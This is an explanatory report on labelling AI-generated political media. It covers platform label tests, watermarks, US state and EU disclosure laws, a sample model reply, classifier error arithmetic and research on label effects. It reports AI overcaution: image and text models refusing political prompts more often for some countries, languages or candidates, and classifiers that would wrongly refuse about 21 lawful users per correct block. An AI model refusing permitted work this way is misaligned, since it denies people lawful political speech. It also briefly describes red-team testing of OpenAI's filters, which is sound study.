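Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested in autumn 2025 whether platforms label AI content as promised. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 of the posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

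Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Most platforms had improved, but Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items. Then in September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them to four platforms and checked for labels a day later.

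| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in September, or 61%. Two of the 17 files had no machine-readable mark that the researchers could detect. Excluding those two files raises the rate only to 65%, so the platforms were responsible for most of the missing labels.

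Instagram's rate rose from 14% to 82% between the two tests, but they used different tools and the later one was small. Six of the 14 Instagram labels in the later test also seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which viewers have to tap to see. Counting only labels visible while scrolling, the later rate was about 47%.

Some of the failures come from incompatible formats. In March, Instagram appeared to read the IPTC's ordinary photo metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but missed Google's files because they used a more complex version of C2PA. The IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both formats, which would take little work.

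By September, every platform in the test labelled every file from Gemini. But a provider's marks evidently don't guarantee a label. OpenAI's files also carried C2PA metadata and SynthID, yet TikTok labelled none of them and YouTube missed the one it received, although it had labelled all of Indicator's OpenAI items in March.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see what remained in the files. The platforms had stripped most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read their own signals. This is good evidence for using a watermark as well as metadata. A fact-checker who finds a clip on social media may therefore be able to trace it even when the platform showed no label.

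These tests were easier than a real campaign would be, because the researchers uploaded files straight from the generator, while an advertisement is usually edited first. The study therefore also searched the four platforms for posts already in circulation, using words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Among 400 of these posts, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which carried a platform's AI label. They could not tell how many of the other 29 had ever contained a mark.

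Paid advertisements go through a separate system. Since June 2026, Meta (2026) has added information to ads, including political ones, when it detects the use of another company's AI tools. The information appears in an "About this ad" tool, which viewers presumably have to open. Television ads may have no such tool, so an invisible mark helps only if the station or a journalist checks the file.

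### Open-weight models, mixed ads and paid plans

The most common objection is that a determined deceiver will use an open-weight model that adds no mark. Some developers of open models cooperate, and NVIDIA is working with Google to watermark video from its Cosmos models. But Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark is harder to protect when outsiders have the whole model, and that work on this problem is unfinished.

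Refusal has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because it gives every refused campaign a reason to switch providers. Labelling gives that reason only to sponsors who fear being traced, though their ads will include some of the most deceptive.

Mixed advertisements are harder to label. In February 2026, Jasmine Crockett, then a candidate in the Texas Democratic Senate primary, released an ad that ended with her surrounded by a huge crowd. The Texas Tribune (2026) checked the ad with Gemini, which identified the final image as made with Google's AI. Crockett's campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but did not say whether it had used AI.

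Both accounts could be true, since an ad can include one generated shot among many filmed ones. Labeling the whole ad "AI-generated" would mislead viewers about the filmed shots. A label inside the generated shot would be more accurate, because it would appear only when the fake crowd did. But it might be on screen for only two seconds, and a law could require a longer notice. Invisible marks can help identify the generated shot. Gemini can report which segments of a video contain Google's watermark, according to PPC Land, although Gowal and colleagues list partly marked content among the problems that still need work.

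Another gap is that some AI tools put a visible mark on free users' work but leave it off for paying customers. Campaigns can afford to pay, so a visible label on the free plan would mostly apply to fans and hobbyists. ElevenLabs introduced even its invisible mark to free users first. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that providers have a commercial reason to do better, and point to reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly because it might reduce usage.

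A provider can keep the invisible mark on every plan and let users request a copy without the visible one. A professional user may have a good reason to want such a copy, such as having to add the disclosure wording California requires instead. China's rules already allow these requests and require providers to keep a record of them, which would be useful if the clip later appeared with no label at all.

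### Google's and Meta's complaints

Google and Meta signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026 but criticised the rules when they signed. Google's Massin argued that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still changing could work against Europe's aims of competitiveness and simpler regulation. PPC Land reports that Meta's Markus Reinisch warned against a growing number of labels "overwhelming people" and against more complexity for providers.

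Both companies sell AI advertising tools and would have to pay for compliance, so they have an interest in lighter rules. But they have a point about visible labels. If a generator, an advertiser and a platform each add a notice to the same ad, viewers may stop reading the notices. The objection is weak against invisible marks because viewers don't see them.

The companies could also reduce the confusion themselves by using a common icon with plain words, which would leave less need for extra notices. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms' AI labels differ in wording, position and prominence. Of the 31 sampled posts with a visible AI notice in the picture itself, 14 had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which viewers would have to recognise to understand.

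## The case for leaving disclosure to the user

A provider's label often won't satisfy a state's disclosure law, so the sponsor has to add its own notice. Supporters of leaving disclosure to the user think the provider should make the requested video, perhaps with an invisible mark in the file, and the campaign that publishes it should be responsible for the visible label.

### Why the duty falls on the sponsor

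The confession video could need a label in September but not in June, and a campaign may generate it before deciding when to run it.

Besides the date, the disclosure an ad needs depends on the state, medium, sponsor, production technique and audience. Divya Sridhar lists these factors in *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026) and notes that a notice designed for television may not work in a six-second video or an audio ad. The sponsor makes most of these choices, and approves the final cut, after the model has delivered the file. If an editor keeps the cloned voice but replaces the picture, a label the provider put in the picture disappears, though the ad may still need one.

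The sponsor is also the party that courts can reach. The R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, counted 20 states with election-deepfake laws in November 2024, 13 of which relied only on civil penalties. These usually let the person in the deepfake ask a court to stop its distribution. A campaign that knows it may have to defend an ad in court has a good reason to label it correctly. A clear rule about who is responsible also keeps each party from assuming that another has added the label.

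Political consultants favor this arrangement. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a survey of 213 members of the consultants' association, asked who should lead in setting standards for AI in campaigns. Only 4% chose the technology companies that make the tools, while 44% chose governments and most of the rest chose industry bodies or campaigns. Consultants have a stake in this question, since they are the customers a supplier would overrule.

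The argument from knowledge and liability is a strong reason for users, rather than providers, to write the disclaimers that state law requires. But it doesn't relieve providers of all responsibility. A provider can mark a file as AI-made without knowing anything about the election, so the argument is a weak objection to embedding a watermark.

### Who should judge political speech

A second reason to leave disclosure to the user is that a private company is a poor choice to decide whether a political item is deceptive. A user whose request a model refuses usually gets no hearing, whereas a sponsor who loses in court can appeal. Voters also never find out about the refused item. Federal judges have been reluctant to let even elected legislatures require labels on political satire.

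The R Street Institute objects to governments making these decisions too. Its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) argues that disclosure laws are more than the simple transparency measures they appear to be, because officials have to enforce them. Whether an item needs a label often depends on how deceptive or inaccurate it is, so courts and regulators end up ruling on what is true in the middle of a campaign. The report's main example is Montana's bill, which provided for court orders, fines and, for repeat offenders, criminal prosecution and up to two years in prison.

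But most of these laws require officials to answer a narrower question. Under the Oregon definition that VanderHart quotes, officials must decide whether a reasonable person would believe the depiction and whether the speech or conduct occurred. For the confession video, they would have to find out whether the candidate ever said those words on camera, not whether he is corrupt. A campaign could be right about the corruption and still have to label the fake footage.

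This reply works well for the confession video but less well for satire. Whether a reasonable person would believe something is a matter of judgement, and Montana's regulator took months to decide that altered photographs of politicians holding pride flags were satire. A rule requiring a label whenever AI made any part of an ad would avoid that judgement, but it would also cover the generated handshake.

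R Street also argues that labels could draw attention to false claims and help them spread. If voters learn to distrust labelled items, they may start to trust unlabelled ones, and most political falsehoods will never carry a label. For example, an ad can mislead with a real quotation. Tuquero (2026), a PolitiFact reporter, describes how James Talarico's critics quoted his remark about a "giant welcome mat" at the border but left out the "lock on the door" that came with it.

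R Street offers no evidence for the size of this effect. If it is large, it counts against sponsors' voluntary labels as much as legally required ones, so it supports having fewer labels of every kind rather than leaving the legal duty with the sponsor. A few months earlier, R Street had been friendlier to disclosure, calling it "a familiar concept" and comparing it with the notices that campaign-finance rules already require.

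### Cameras, actors and editing software

People don't generally expect a camera maker to check whether a campaign ad is honest, or editing software to block a misleading cut. One Republican consultant in AAPC's survey applied the same reasoning to AI, writing that AI dramatizations are "ethically no different than actors".

The comparison is fair for some ads. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, mentions a group in Oklahoma that spent more than $200,000 on a television ad showing the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. An editor could have made that picture with photo software twenty years ago. The generated crowd isn't new either, since a campaign could always hire extras or borrow footage from a bigger rally.

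The confession video is harder to fit into the comparison, because the AI version has the rival's own face and voice, while an actor playing the rival is visibly somebody else. In Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*, the Democratic video producer Nicolas Magalhaes objects to a Republican video in which an AI version of Chuck Schumer spoke a quotation that Schumer had really given to a news outlet. Magalhaes admits that his profession has always clipped and remixed what politicians said, but "at least they actually spoke those words". An invented confession is much further from ordinary editing than the Schumer video.

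Generative models also make political media cheaper to produce. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods used to "require a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble. Lower costs help honest campaigns too. Julie Sweet of the AAPC made this point to NOTUS (2025), describing small campaigns that need many digital ads but don't have a $200,000 production budget.

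I think the biggest difference is in what the maker of the tool learns.

A model provider receives a description of the scene the user wants, which a camera maker never does. When the request is "make him confess to taking a bribe, for our election ad", the provider's position is closer to a hired video editor's than to a camera maker's. A chatbot can also reply to the user, unlike a camera. The comparison to a camera maker holds better for open-weight models, because once a user has downloaded the files, the developer sees no more of the work than a camera maker would.

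### Silence, terms of use and active help

The simplest way for a provider to leave disclosure to the user is to have the model return the clip and nothing else. This suits a consultant who already has a lawyer, but it doesn't help a volunteer who has never heard of the state's disclosure law.

A provider's terms of use can also require users to put a visible label on every realistic political depiction of a real person. This rule would apply even in the 19 states without an election-deepfake law, and the provider could suspend the account of a sponsor who broke it. A term that only required users to obey disclosure laws would add little, because those laws already bind them.

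Suspension has a mixed record. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes three candidates in the 2024 presidential race who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. OpenAI suspended two of the chatbots, Dean Phillips's and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, but Kennedy's returned on another company's model. Chatbots are also an easy case, because they stop working when the provider cuts them off. A campaign that has downloaded the confession video can keep running it after losing its account.

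Researchers disagree about how much such terms restrained campaigns in 2024. Woolley and Trauthig (2024) interviewed digital marketing experts for *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* and concluded that campaigns' use of AI was ungoverned. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which published Jackson and Harper's report, credited company policies with helping to prevent misuse (CDT, 2025). But Harper himself said in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that campaigns were restrained mainly by their own belief that voters would punish deepfakes, and that this belief was "crumbling". If he is right, preventing misuse will depend more on terms of use than it did in 2024.

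The remaining option is for the model to tell the user that an AI disclosure may be required, ask where the item will run, and offer a version with suitable wording.

### A reply to the confession request

Suppose that the provider's rules allow the confession video and the user has said that it is for an election ad. A model offering active help might reply:

> I can make this, but I first need to know whether the candidate really said it, which state the ad will run in and on what dates, who is paying for it, and what office the candidate is running for. If the candidate didn't say it, the clip will show a real person confessing to something that didn't happen. Many states require a notice on realistic fakes in election ads, and a few ban some of these videos even with a notice. I suggest keeping this text on screen for the whole clip: "This video was made with AI. It shows speech and conduct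 that did not occur." Your state may require different words or a minimum size, which its election office or a lawyer can confirm before you publish. A notice also won't protect you if the clip is defamatory. If you'd rather avoid the problem, I can make an obvious cartoon or write a script about the candidate's actual record.

This helps an honest but inexperienced user much more than a reply that doesn't mention disclosure does. The user learns that the law may apply, gets clearer wording than a bare "AI-generated", and hears about alternatives before publishing. The AAPC Foundation's *AAPC Member Views on Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) found that consultants agreed on the need to disclose generated content but still had questions about how, and the suggested text helps with those questions.

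A dishonest user can ignore all of it by saying that the confession is real, naming a state without a disclosure law, or cropping the text out afterwards. The silent and active replies then lead to the same ad, except that the active one leaves a record of the warning. Even an honest user who keeps the text may do harm, since nearly half of the warned viewers in one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments still relied on a fake confession. So for this request, active help is clearly better than silence, but not necessarily better than refusal.

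It fits the cloned Spanish speech much better. The candidate has agreed to it and the words are hers, so the main risk is that the campaign overlooks a label it would gladly add. For the burglar cartoon, the same questions would only be a nuisance. Sridhar notes that campaigns use AI to turn one approved ad into hundreds of versions for different audiences. Nobody will read the same warning hundreds of times, so a provider could ask once per project and apply the answer to every version.

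### When the reminder is wrong

A reminder can mislead users if it is wrong about the law. For example, a model that lacks information about September's ruling in Montana might still remind users there to add a label, and they might label a joke unnecessarily.

False reassurance is worse. A model might tell a user that a label is enough in a state that bans the video outright, or correctly say in June that no restriction applies yet but fail to mention that one will. Texas bans political deepfakes in the last 30 days before an election. Tuquero found that most of the AI ads about Talarico that Citizens for Sanity posted in June were still on the group's X profile on 22 June. A sponsor that legally posts such an ad in June and leaves it up could face a legal question in October, when the ban begins to apply.

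Suggested disclosure wording carries a similar risk, because a sponsor may assume that using it is enough to comply with the law. Sridhar warns that a state can also have rules on duration or metadata. If liability depends on what the sponsor knew, the sponsor could even cite the mistaken reminder in its defence.

Providers should write reminders carefully because of these risks, but the risks are not a good reason to omit them. A provider can have lawyers maintain a dated table of state rules for the model to consult instead of relying on its memory. The reply should use "may" where the law is uncertain, because a general, slightly vague reminder does less damage than a precise one that is wrong. It should also give the date of the information and link to the state election office.

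### Sponsors who choose not to disclose

The main objection to leaving disclosure to the user is that sponsors often don't disclose. The Wesleyan Media Project found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the AI ads it had identified by September. Some of those ads weren't required to carry one, but the figure gives little reason to rely on sponsors' goodwill.

Campaigns give several reasons for leaving labels off or keeping them small. Jonathan Lockwood in Oregon said his videos were too outlandish to fool anyone. Others argue that the content is essentially true. The National Republican Senatorial Committee's video showed a fake James Talarico reading his real posts, and the committee's spokeswoman said Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words" (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026). The video was labeled "AI-generated" in small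 type in a corner.

Another reason is commercial. According to Raw Story, Sweet complains that a disclaimer can make viewers distrust an honest ad. Her association wants federal rules to replace the state laws and require labels only for "deceptive" AI content. Megan Sullivan, a Democratic consultant, said of the committee's Schumer video that "if they had to put the label on it, they wouldn't do it". The video already had "AI GENERATED" in the corner, so she presumably meant a label that viewers would notice.

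A reminder doesn't change any of these motives, but it can fix ignorance, and AAPC's survey gives a rough idea of how common that is. Among the consultants, 68% were very or somewhat familiar with state disclosure laws or proposals, and 30% were not very or not at all familiar. Only 15% were very familiar, so many could probably use help with the details. But AAPC also reports that most members knew about the laws and weren't yet changing how they worked, which suggests that information alone has a limited effect. Fans and volunteers probably know less than consultants and may benefit more.

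There appears to be no public test of whether reminders from a generative model lead sponsors to label more ads. The nearest evidence is Raw Story's report that many of the AI ads in the Wesleyan count were identifiable only because they ran in states that require disclosure. Some sponsors evidently add a label when the law requires one, so a reminder that names a specific legal duty and a fine may work better than a general appeal to honesty.

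The consultants who make these ads tend to disapprove of hiding the use of AI. In AAPC's survey, 76% called it unethical to generate realistic audio of a candidate's printed quotation without disclosure, compared with 40% if the ad disclosed it. Among Republican consultants, 68% objected to the undisclosed version. If a model offered the label when it produced the media, most of these consultants would already think it right to use it.

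Default wording could also improve the labels that sponsors do add. The Texas Tribune describes a satirical video by Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, in which the narrator mentions AI only at the end. Ken Paxton's ad of John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett closed with small text calling some of its AI content "satire that does not represent real events", which seems written as much for legal defence as to inform voters. Viewers who stop watching early would miss both disclosures. If a model delivered the clip with readable text on screen from the first frame, those viewers would see the disclosure unless the sponsor took steps to hide it.

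## Whether a model can tell that a disclosure is owed

Suggesting a label, adding one and refusing the request each work better if the model can tell which requests will lead to media that needs a disclosure. Seven facts are enough to decide most cases, but a typical prompt contains one or two of them.

| Fact | Can the model see it in the prompt or output? | Can the user supply it? | Can the provider verify it? |
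|---|---|---|---|
| Who will publish the item | Only if the user mentions it | Yes | Rarely, though account details may help |
| Where it will run | No, though language and scenery give hints | Yes | No |
| When it will run | No | Yes | It can look up the election date, but not the publication date |
| Which office the person seeks | Sometimes, for well-known politicians | Yes | Usually, from public candidate lists |
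| Whether the person consented | No | Yes | Yes, with a live check of face and voice |
| Whether the scene is false | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes for public events, rarely for private ones |
| Whether viewers would take it as real | Partly, because realism is visible | Only as an opinion | No |

The user may not know the first three either, because a campaign can make a clip before deciding where and when to run it.

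Consent is easier to verify, but it may not remove the need for a disclosure. The European Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff as a deepfake, even though the executive has presumably agreed to it.

It is hard to establish that a private event did not happen. A model with a search tool would find no news report of the rival's confession, but it would also find none if somebody had secretly recorded a real confession the night before.

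Models would find it even harder to judge what viewers will believe. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*, describes a June ad by Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, in which he drives a tractor towards the fallen Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer. At the end, an AI version of the state's attorney general tells viewers that Michigan law requires her to say that AI generated the video. A model could judge how photorealistic the tractor looks, but it couldn't infer from that whether voters would believe the scene.

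The provider also knows whether the item is a picture, a recording or a video, and how its system made it. Either fact can affect whether the law requires a disclosure.

### The confession video in four places

Suppose the campaign worker's prompt for the confession video mentions an election ad but gives no state, office or date.

If the rival is running for the Louisiana state senate, the ad probably needs an AI disclosure. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 806* (2026) covers messages that expressly urge a vote, or that viewers can reasonably interpret only as an appeal for one. It has no fixed pre-election window, although closeness to the election counts as context. The clip the model generates may not qualify until an editor adds a slogan, and the model will never see that slogan.

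The Act also has an odd condition that the item must falsely appear to replace one individual's likeness with the candidate's. A face swap meets this condition, but a clip generated entirely from text replaces nobody's likeness, so a sponsor could argue that the clip needs no label. A court might reject this argument because the legislature's stated aim was to stop AI images and voices from deceiving the public. The model should suggest the label either way.

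The same clip needs no label if the rival is running for Congress, because the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 18:1483* excludes federal candidates from its definition. A state senator running for Congress may be an exception, because the Act also covers elected officials "subject to recall".

In Maryland, the worker could commit an offence just by making the clip, so the model should decline and offer a script or a cartoon. A sponsor could argue that the clip harms only the rival, not voters. The sponsor could also argue that a prominent label takes the clip outside the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), which covers only depictions that an ordinary person would conclude are real. A model that relied on either argument would expose the user to a possible prison sentence.

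The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* makes it an offence to create a deceptive video of a real person and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. For the election of 3 November 2026, publishing such a video in mid-October could be a crime, while publishing it in August and taking it down before October would not break this law. The model should decline to make the video for mid-October, but it can make it for August and tell the user the date by which it has to come down.

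A model could get even the length of the window wrong. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401*, a 2025 bill, would have deleted the 30-day limit, but MultiState still listed the limit in July 2026. A model that mistook the bill for law would refuse requests that Texas allows.

In the European Union, a campaign that publishes the clip must disclose that AI made it, while a private individual who posts it on social media in a personal capacity apparently need not. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the Commission's May draft would have required labels on private creations shared on social platforms if they could influence political opinion. The final guidelines reversed this two months later. A model with only the draft in its training data would wrongly tell fans that they must label the clip.

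American and European rules can also both apply to one clip. The Commission interprets the Act as binding a professional user outside the Union who foresees that people there will see the item, for example because it is posted on the globally accessible internet. Under that reading, a Louisiana congressional campaign that owes no state label could owe a European one. European regulators seem unlikely to pursue the campaign, but a model that checks only state law would miss the possible obligation.

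### The other three requests

The next table applies the same settings to all four requests. "Make" means make the media without a visible label, and "label" means make it with one. The table assumes that the user answers truthfully and that every file carries a machine-readable mark. It covers only the laws just described, not defamation or the provider's own rules.

| Setting | Rival's confession | Own candidate's voice in Spanish | Realistic cheering crowd | Burglar cartoon |
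|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, state race | Label | Spoken notice in an automated call; doubtful elsewhere | Make | Make |
| Louisiana, federal race | Make | Probably a spoken notice in an automated call | Make | Make |
| Maryland | Decline | Make | Make | Make |
| Texas, within 30 days of an election | Decline | Make as audio | Make as a still picture; video is riskier | Make |
| Texas, earlier | Make, with an end date | Make | Make | Make |
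| EU, campaign publishes | Label | Label | Label | Make |
| EU, private individual publishes | Make | Make | Make | Make |

The prompt is the same throughout each column, but the right response to the confession video ranges from making it without a label to declining to make it. Only the cartoon gets the same response in every case.

Whether the Spanish speech needs a disclosure depends on how the campaign delivers it, because Louisiana has a separate law on automated calls. Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026) dates that law to 1 August. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 639* counts people who hold federal office as elected officials, so the law on calls may cover a member of Congress even though the advertising rule doesn't cover congressional candidates. In the Maryland case, the words are the candidate's own, so "materially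 false information" is hard to prove.

Texas restricts only video of a real person doing something that didn't happen, so the ban doesn't cover audio recordings or still pictures. A video that puts a real candidate in front of a generated crowd is harder to judge, because it might appear to show her addressing a rally that never took place.

The false crowd behind a real speech needs a label in Europe because the Commission's definition of a deepfake includes people and events that could plausibly exist, even if they match nobody real. The guidelines excuse replacing a background for clearly aesthetic reasons, but the crowd changes what viewers believe about the event. The cartoon is a much easier case because the Commission lists an AI-generated cartoon of an existing historical image as an example of something that is not a deepfake.

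### Why most flags would be wrong

Requests that need a disclosure are probably rare among everything people ask an image or video generator to make. This would make even an accurate classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, unreliable if a provider used one to flag these requests instead of asking the questions.

All the figures in the following example are assumptions. Of 1,000,000 requests, 500 lead to an item that owes a disclosure. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 475 requests correctly, misses 25, and flags 9,995 of the other 999,500 wrongly. The share of flags that are right is:

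$$\frac{475}{475+9{,}995}\approx 4.5\%$$

Catching more of the requests that need a disclosure barely increases the share of the classifier's flags that are correct. Even if it caught all 500, only 4.8% of its flags would be correct. That share depends more on how common these requests are and how often the classifier raises a false alarm.

| Requests per million that owe a disclosure | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
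|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 95% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 1% | 32% |

At the original rate of 500 per million, half of the classifier's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 2,100 of the requests that need no disclosure. If the same classifier were used in a tool sold mainly to political consultants, a much larger share of its flags would be right, because far more of the requests would need a disclosure.

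If the provider refuses every flagged request, it wrongly turns away 21 people for each one it correctly stops. Refusal is then worthwhile only if the good done by stopping one undisclosed item is more than 21 times the harm done by one wrongful refusal. That may be true of a confession video on the eve of an election, but it is unlikely for a generated handshake in a county race.

The same 21 errors do much less harm if the provider adds a visible label instead of refusing. A user who gets an unnecessary "AI-generated" notice still has the picture, can crop it, and may be able to request a clean copy. But a label also prevents less harm than a refusal. If it prevents half as much, labelling still has the better ratio of harm prevented to harm caused whenever a wrong label does less than half the harm of a wrong refusal. The provider can add the machine-readable mark without a classifier.

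Wrong flags would also mostly affect people engaged in lawful political speech, because a classifier is more likely to confuse the confession video with a political cartoon or a media-literacy exercise than with a picture for a menu. The 25 missed requests would probably include many from users who had deliberately left out the word "election".

The system could send fewer labels and warnings to the wrong people if it used the flag only to decide whom to question. Suppose it asks all 10,470 flagged users where, when and by whom the item will be published. Assume that 60% of the 475 who owe a disclosure answer truthfully, and that 2% of the others give answers that wrongly suggest they owe one. The system would then identify 285 requests correctly and about 200 wrongly, so 59% of its labels or warnings would go to the right people. The other 9,795 users who owe no disclosure would lose a few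 seconds answering.

The drawback is that 190 users who owe a disclosure get an unlabelled file by lying. Automatic refusal or labelling would have caught them, at least until they reworded the prompt.

### What developers and researchers have measured

There appears to be no public test of whether an image, audio or video system can tell that an item must carry a disclosure. The available studies measure narrower abilities, such as whether a company's filter blocks what its own policy prohibits.

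The closest match to the assumed classifier is in the Sora 2 system card of September 2025. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers trying to get around its rules, ran them through a version of the model that didn't refuse, and checked whether its filters would have blocked the results. For prohibited political persuasion, the filters stopped 95.52% of the unsafe items and let through 98.67% of the harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.33%. If a disclosure classifier did as well on the assumed million requests, about 3.5% of its flags would be right.

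That comparison may be too harsh, since harmless items from a test designed to cause trouble are probably harder to classify than everyday requests. It is also too lenient in one respect, because deciding whether a video is prohibited persuasion doesn't require knowing the state, the office or the date, which can determine whether a disclosure is owed. Two weeks after OpenAI published its figures, Rubinson and Chomnalez got Sora to illustrate 80% of the false news claims they tried, so the filters' good score on political persuasion evidently didn't mean they could recognise a false event.

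Another OpenAI test shows how much a system can miss if it checks only the prompt. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that deliberately provocative prompts produced 685 images that broke OpenAI's policies. Checking only the prompts would have caught 77.2% of these, checking only the finished images 87.3%, and checking both 96.1%. In the model's slower "thinking" mode, which turned many of the bad requests into harmless pictures, the prompt check caught only 47.8% of the remaining violations, and the two checks together caught 87.5%.

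These results cover all of OpenAI's policies, including those on sex and violence, so the rates for political images could be quite different. They suggest that a provider should look at the output before deciding whether to label it, although the provider can't tell from the image when the campaign will publish it.

OpenAI gives no rate of wrongful blocks for the later Images 2.5, so readers can't work out what share of that system's political flags are correct.

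In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found that two OpenAI image systems disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries. They sent 8,960 prompts about everyday subjects, including politics, to three image systems. Most prompts named a country and used a language spoken there, and the set covered 15 languages. They retried each refused prompt up to five times before counting it as blocked. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 blocked 152 prompts, its newer GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105, and Google's Imagen 4 blocked none.

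The design changed the language and the country together, so it doesn't show which one caused the refusals. It also doesn't show whether the blocked pictures would have misled anyone. But a filter that flags political content more readily in some countries would probably produce more wrong flags there, and if a provider used the filter to trigger refusals, campaigns in those countries would face more wrongful refusals.

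Urman and colleagues mainly studied a step users seldom see, in which the system rewrites the prompt before making the picture. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. A provider that wants to spot election material should check the user's original words, in case the rewriting drops a phrase such as "for our campaign".

Research on satire is even further from what a provider needs. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) tested nine small language models on grading how satirical written comments were. The best got 42% right and the worst 30%, while guessing among the three grades would get about a third right. One model gave a low grade to a highly satirical joke about a supposed immunity booster because the humour was indirect. Today's large models are much more capable and would probably do better, but the test covered only text, and it measured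 the degree of satire, not whether a voter would take something like Nesbitt's tractor seriously.

The evidence on political parties comes only from text models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how even-handedly they treated opposing political sides. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 90%, and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok also refused most often, at 10%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), researchers asked models to predict how favourably voters saw the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, declined to do this for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

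Text models also respond differently depending on the language of a request and the country it concerns. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused questions about political figures very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changed only the place names in requests to isolate the effect of the country. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more when the request concerned China, and treated foreign and fictional countries about the same.

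This evidence shows that changing only a name or a place in a request can change a model's answer, but it doesn't establish that an image or video generator would flag a Democrat's crowd more readily than a Republican's.

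## What labels change in viewers

Suppose a provider correctly decides that the confession video needs a disclosure and adds a visible label. The research on whether such labels help looks contradictory at first. In *Deepfakes in Elections*, a National Conference of State Legislatures presentation, Underhill and Kuckuk told lawmakers that research "isn't clear that disclosure labels work".

Much of the contradiction disappears if we separate five outcomes, because a label can succeed at one and fail at the next. A voter may or may not notice the label. If she does, she may accept that the video is synthetic or decide that the label is wrong. She may know that the video is synthetic and still believe the rival took a bribe, or reject the bribe story and still like him less. Finally, she may share the clip or change her vote.

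### Noticing the label

*In Disclaimers We Trust*, a 2024 study by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, tested labels on campaign ads. Scott Brennen, whose team ran the study, described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Each participant saw two ads for invented candidates in county commission races, with either the label Michigan requires, the one Florida requires, or none. The study had a thousand participants, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Many participants didn't notice the labels, which Brennen thinks partly explains why the effects were small.

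No published experiment on labels appears to use real ads from the 2026 midterms. The closest is a study by political consultants that used realistic ads and varied the disclaimer's size and language. Its summary, the AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood*, reports that voters sometimes don't see disclaimers.

People miss labels on still pictures too. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner under an image in a social media post. Some participants said they had overlooked it at first, even though they saw only one post. They would probably miss more banners while scrolling through a feed.

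Participants in one study were also poor at recalling where a news picture had come from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit and some of the AI images had a label.

Labels have less effect overall when some viewers miss them. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning, for example, cut the share of viewers who relied on the fake bribe confession from 86.5% to 47.1%. If, hypothetically, only half of viewers noticed a small label, and it had the same effect on those who did, the share would fall only to about 67%. This is why a provider can't expect small type in a corner to work as well as a prominent warning.

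The video experiments used very prominent warnings. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), the warning appeared on its own for at least five seconds before the clip began. The researchers caution that real labels are often subtler and may have less effect.

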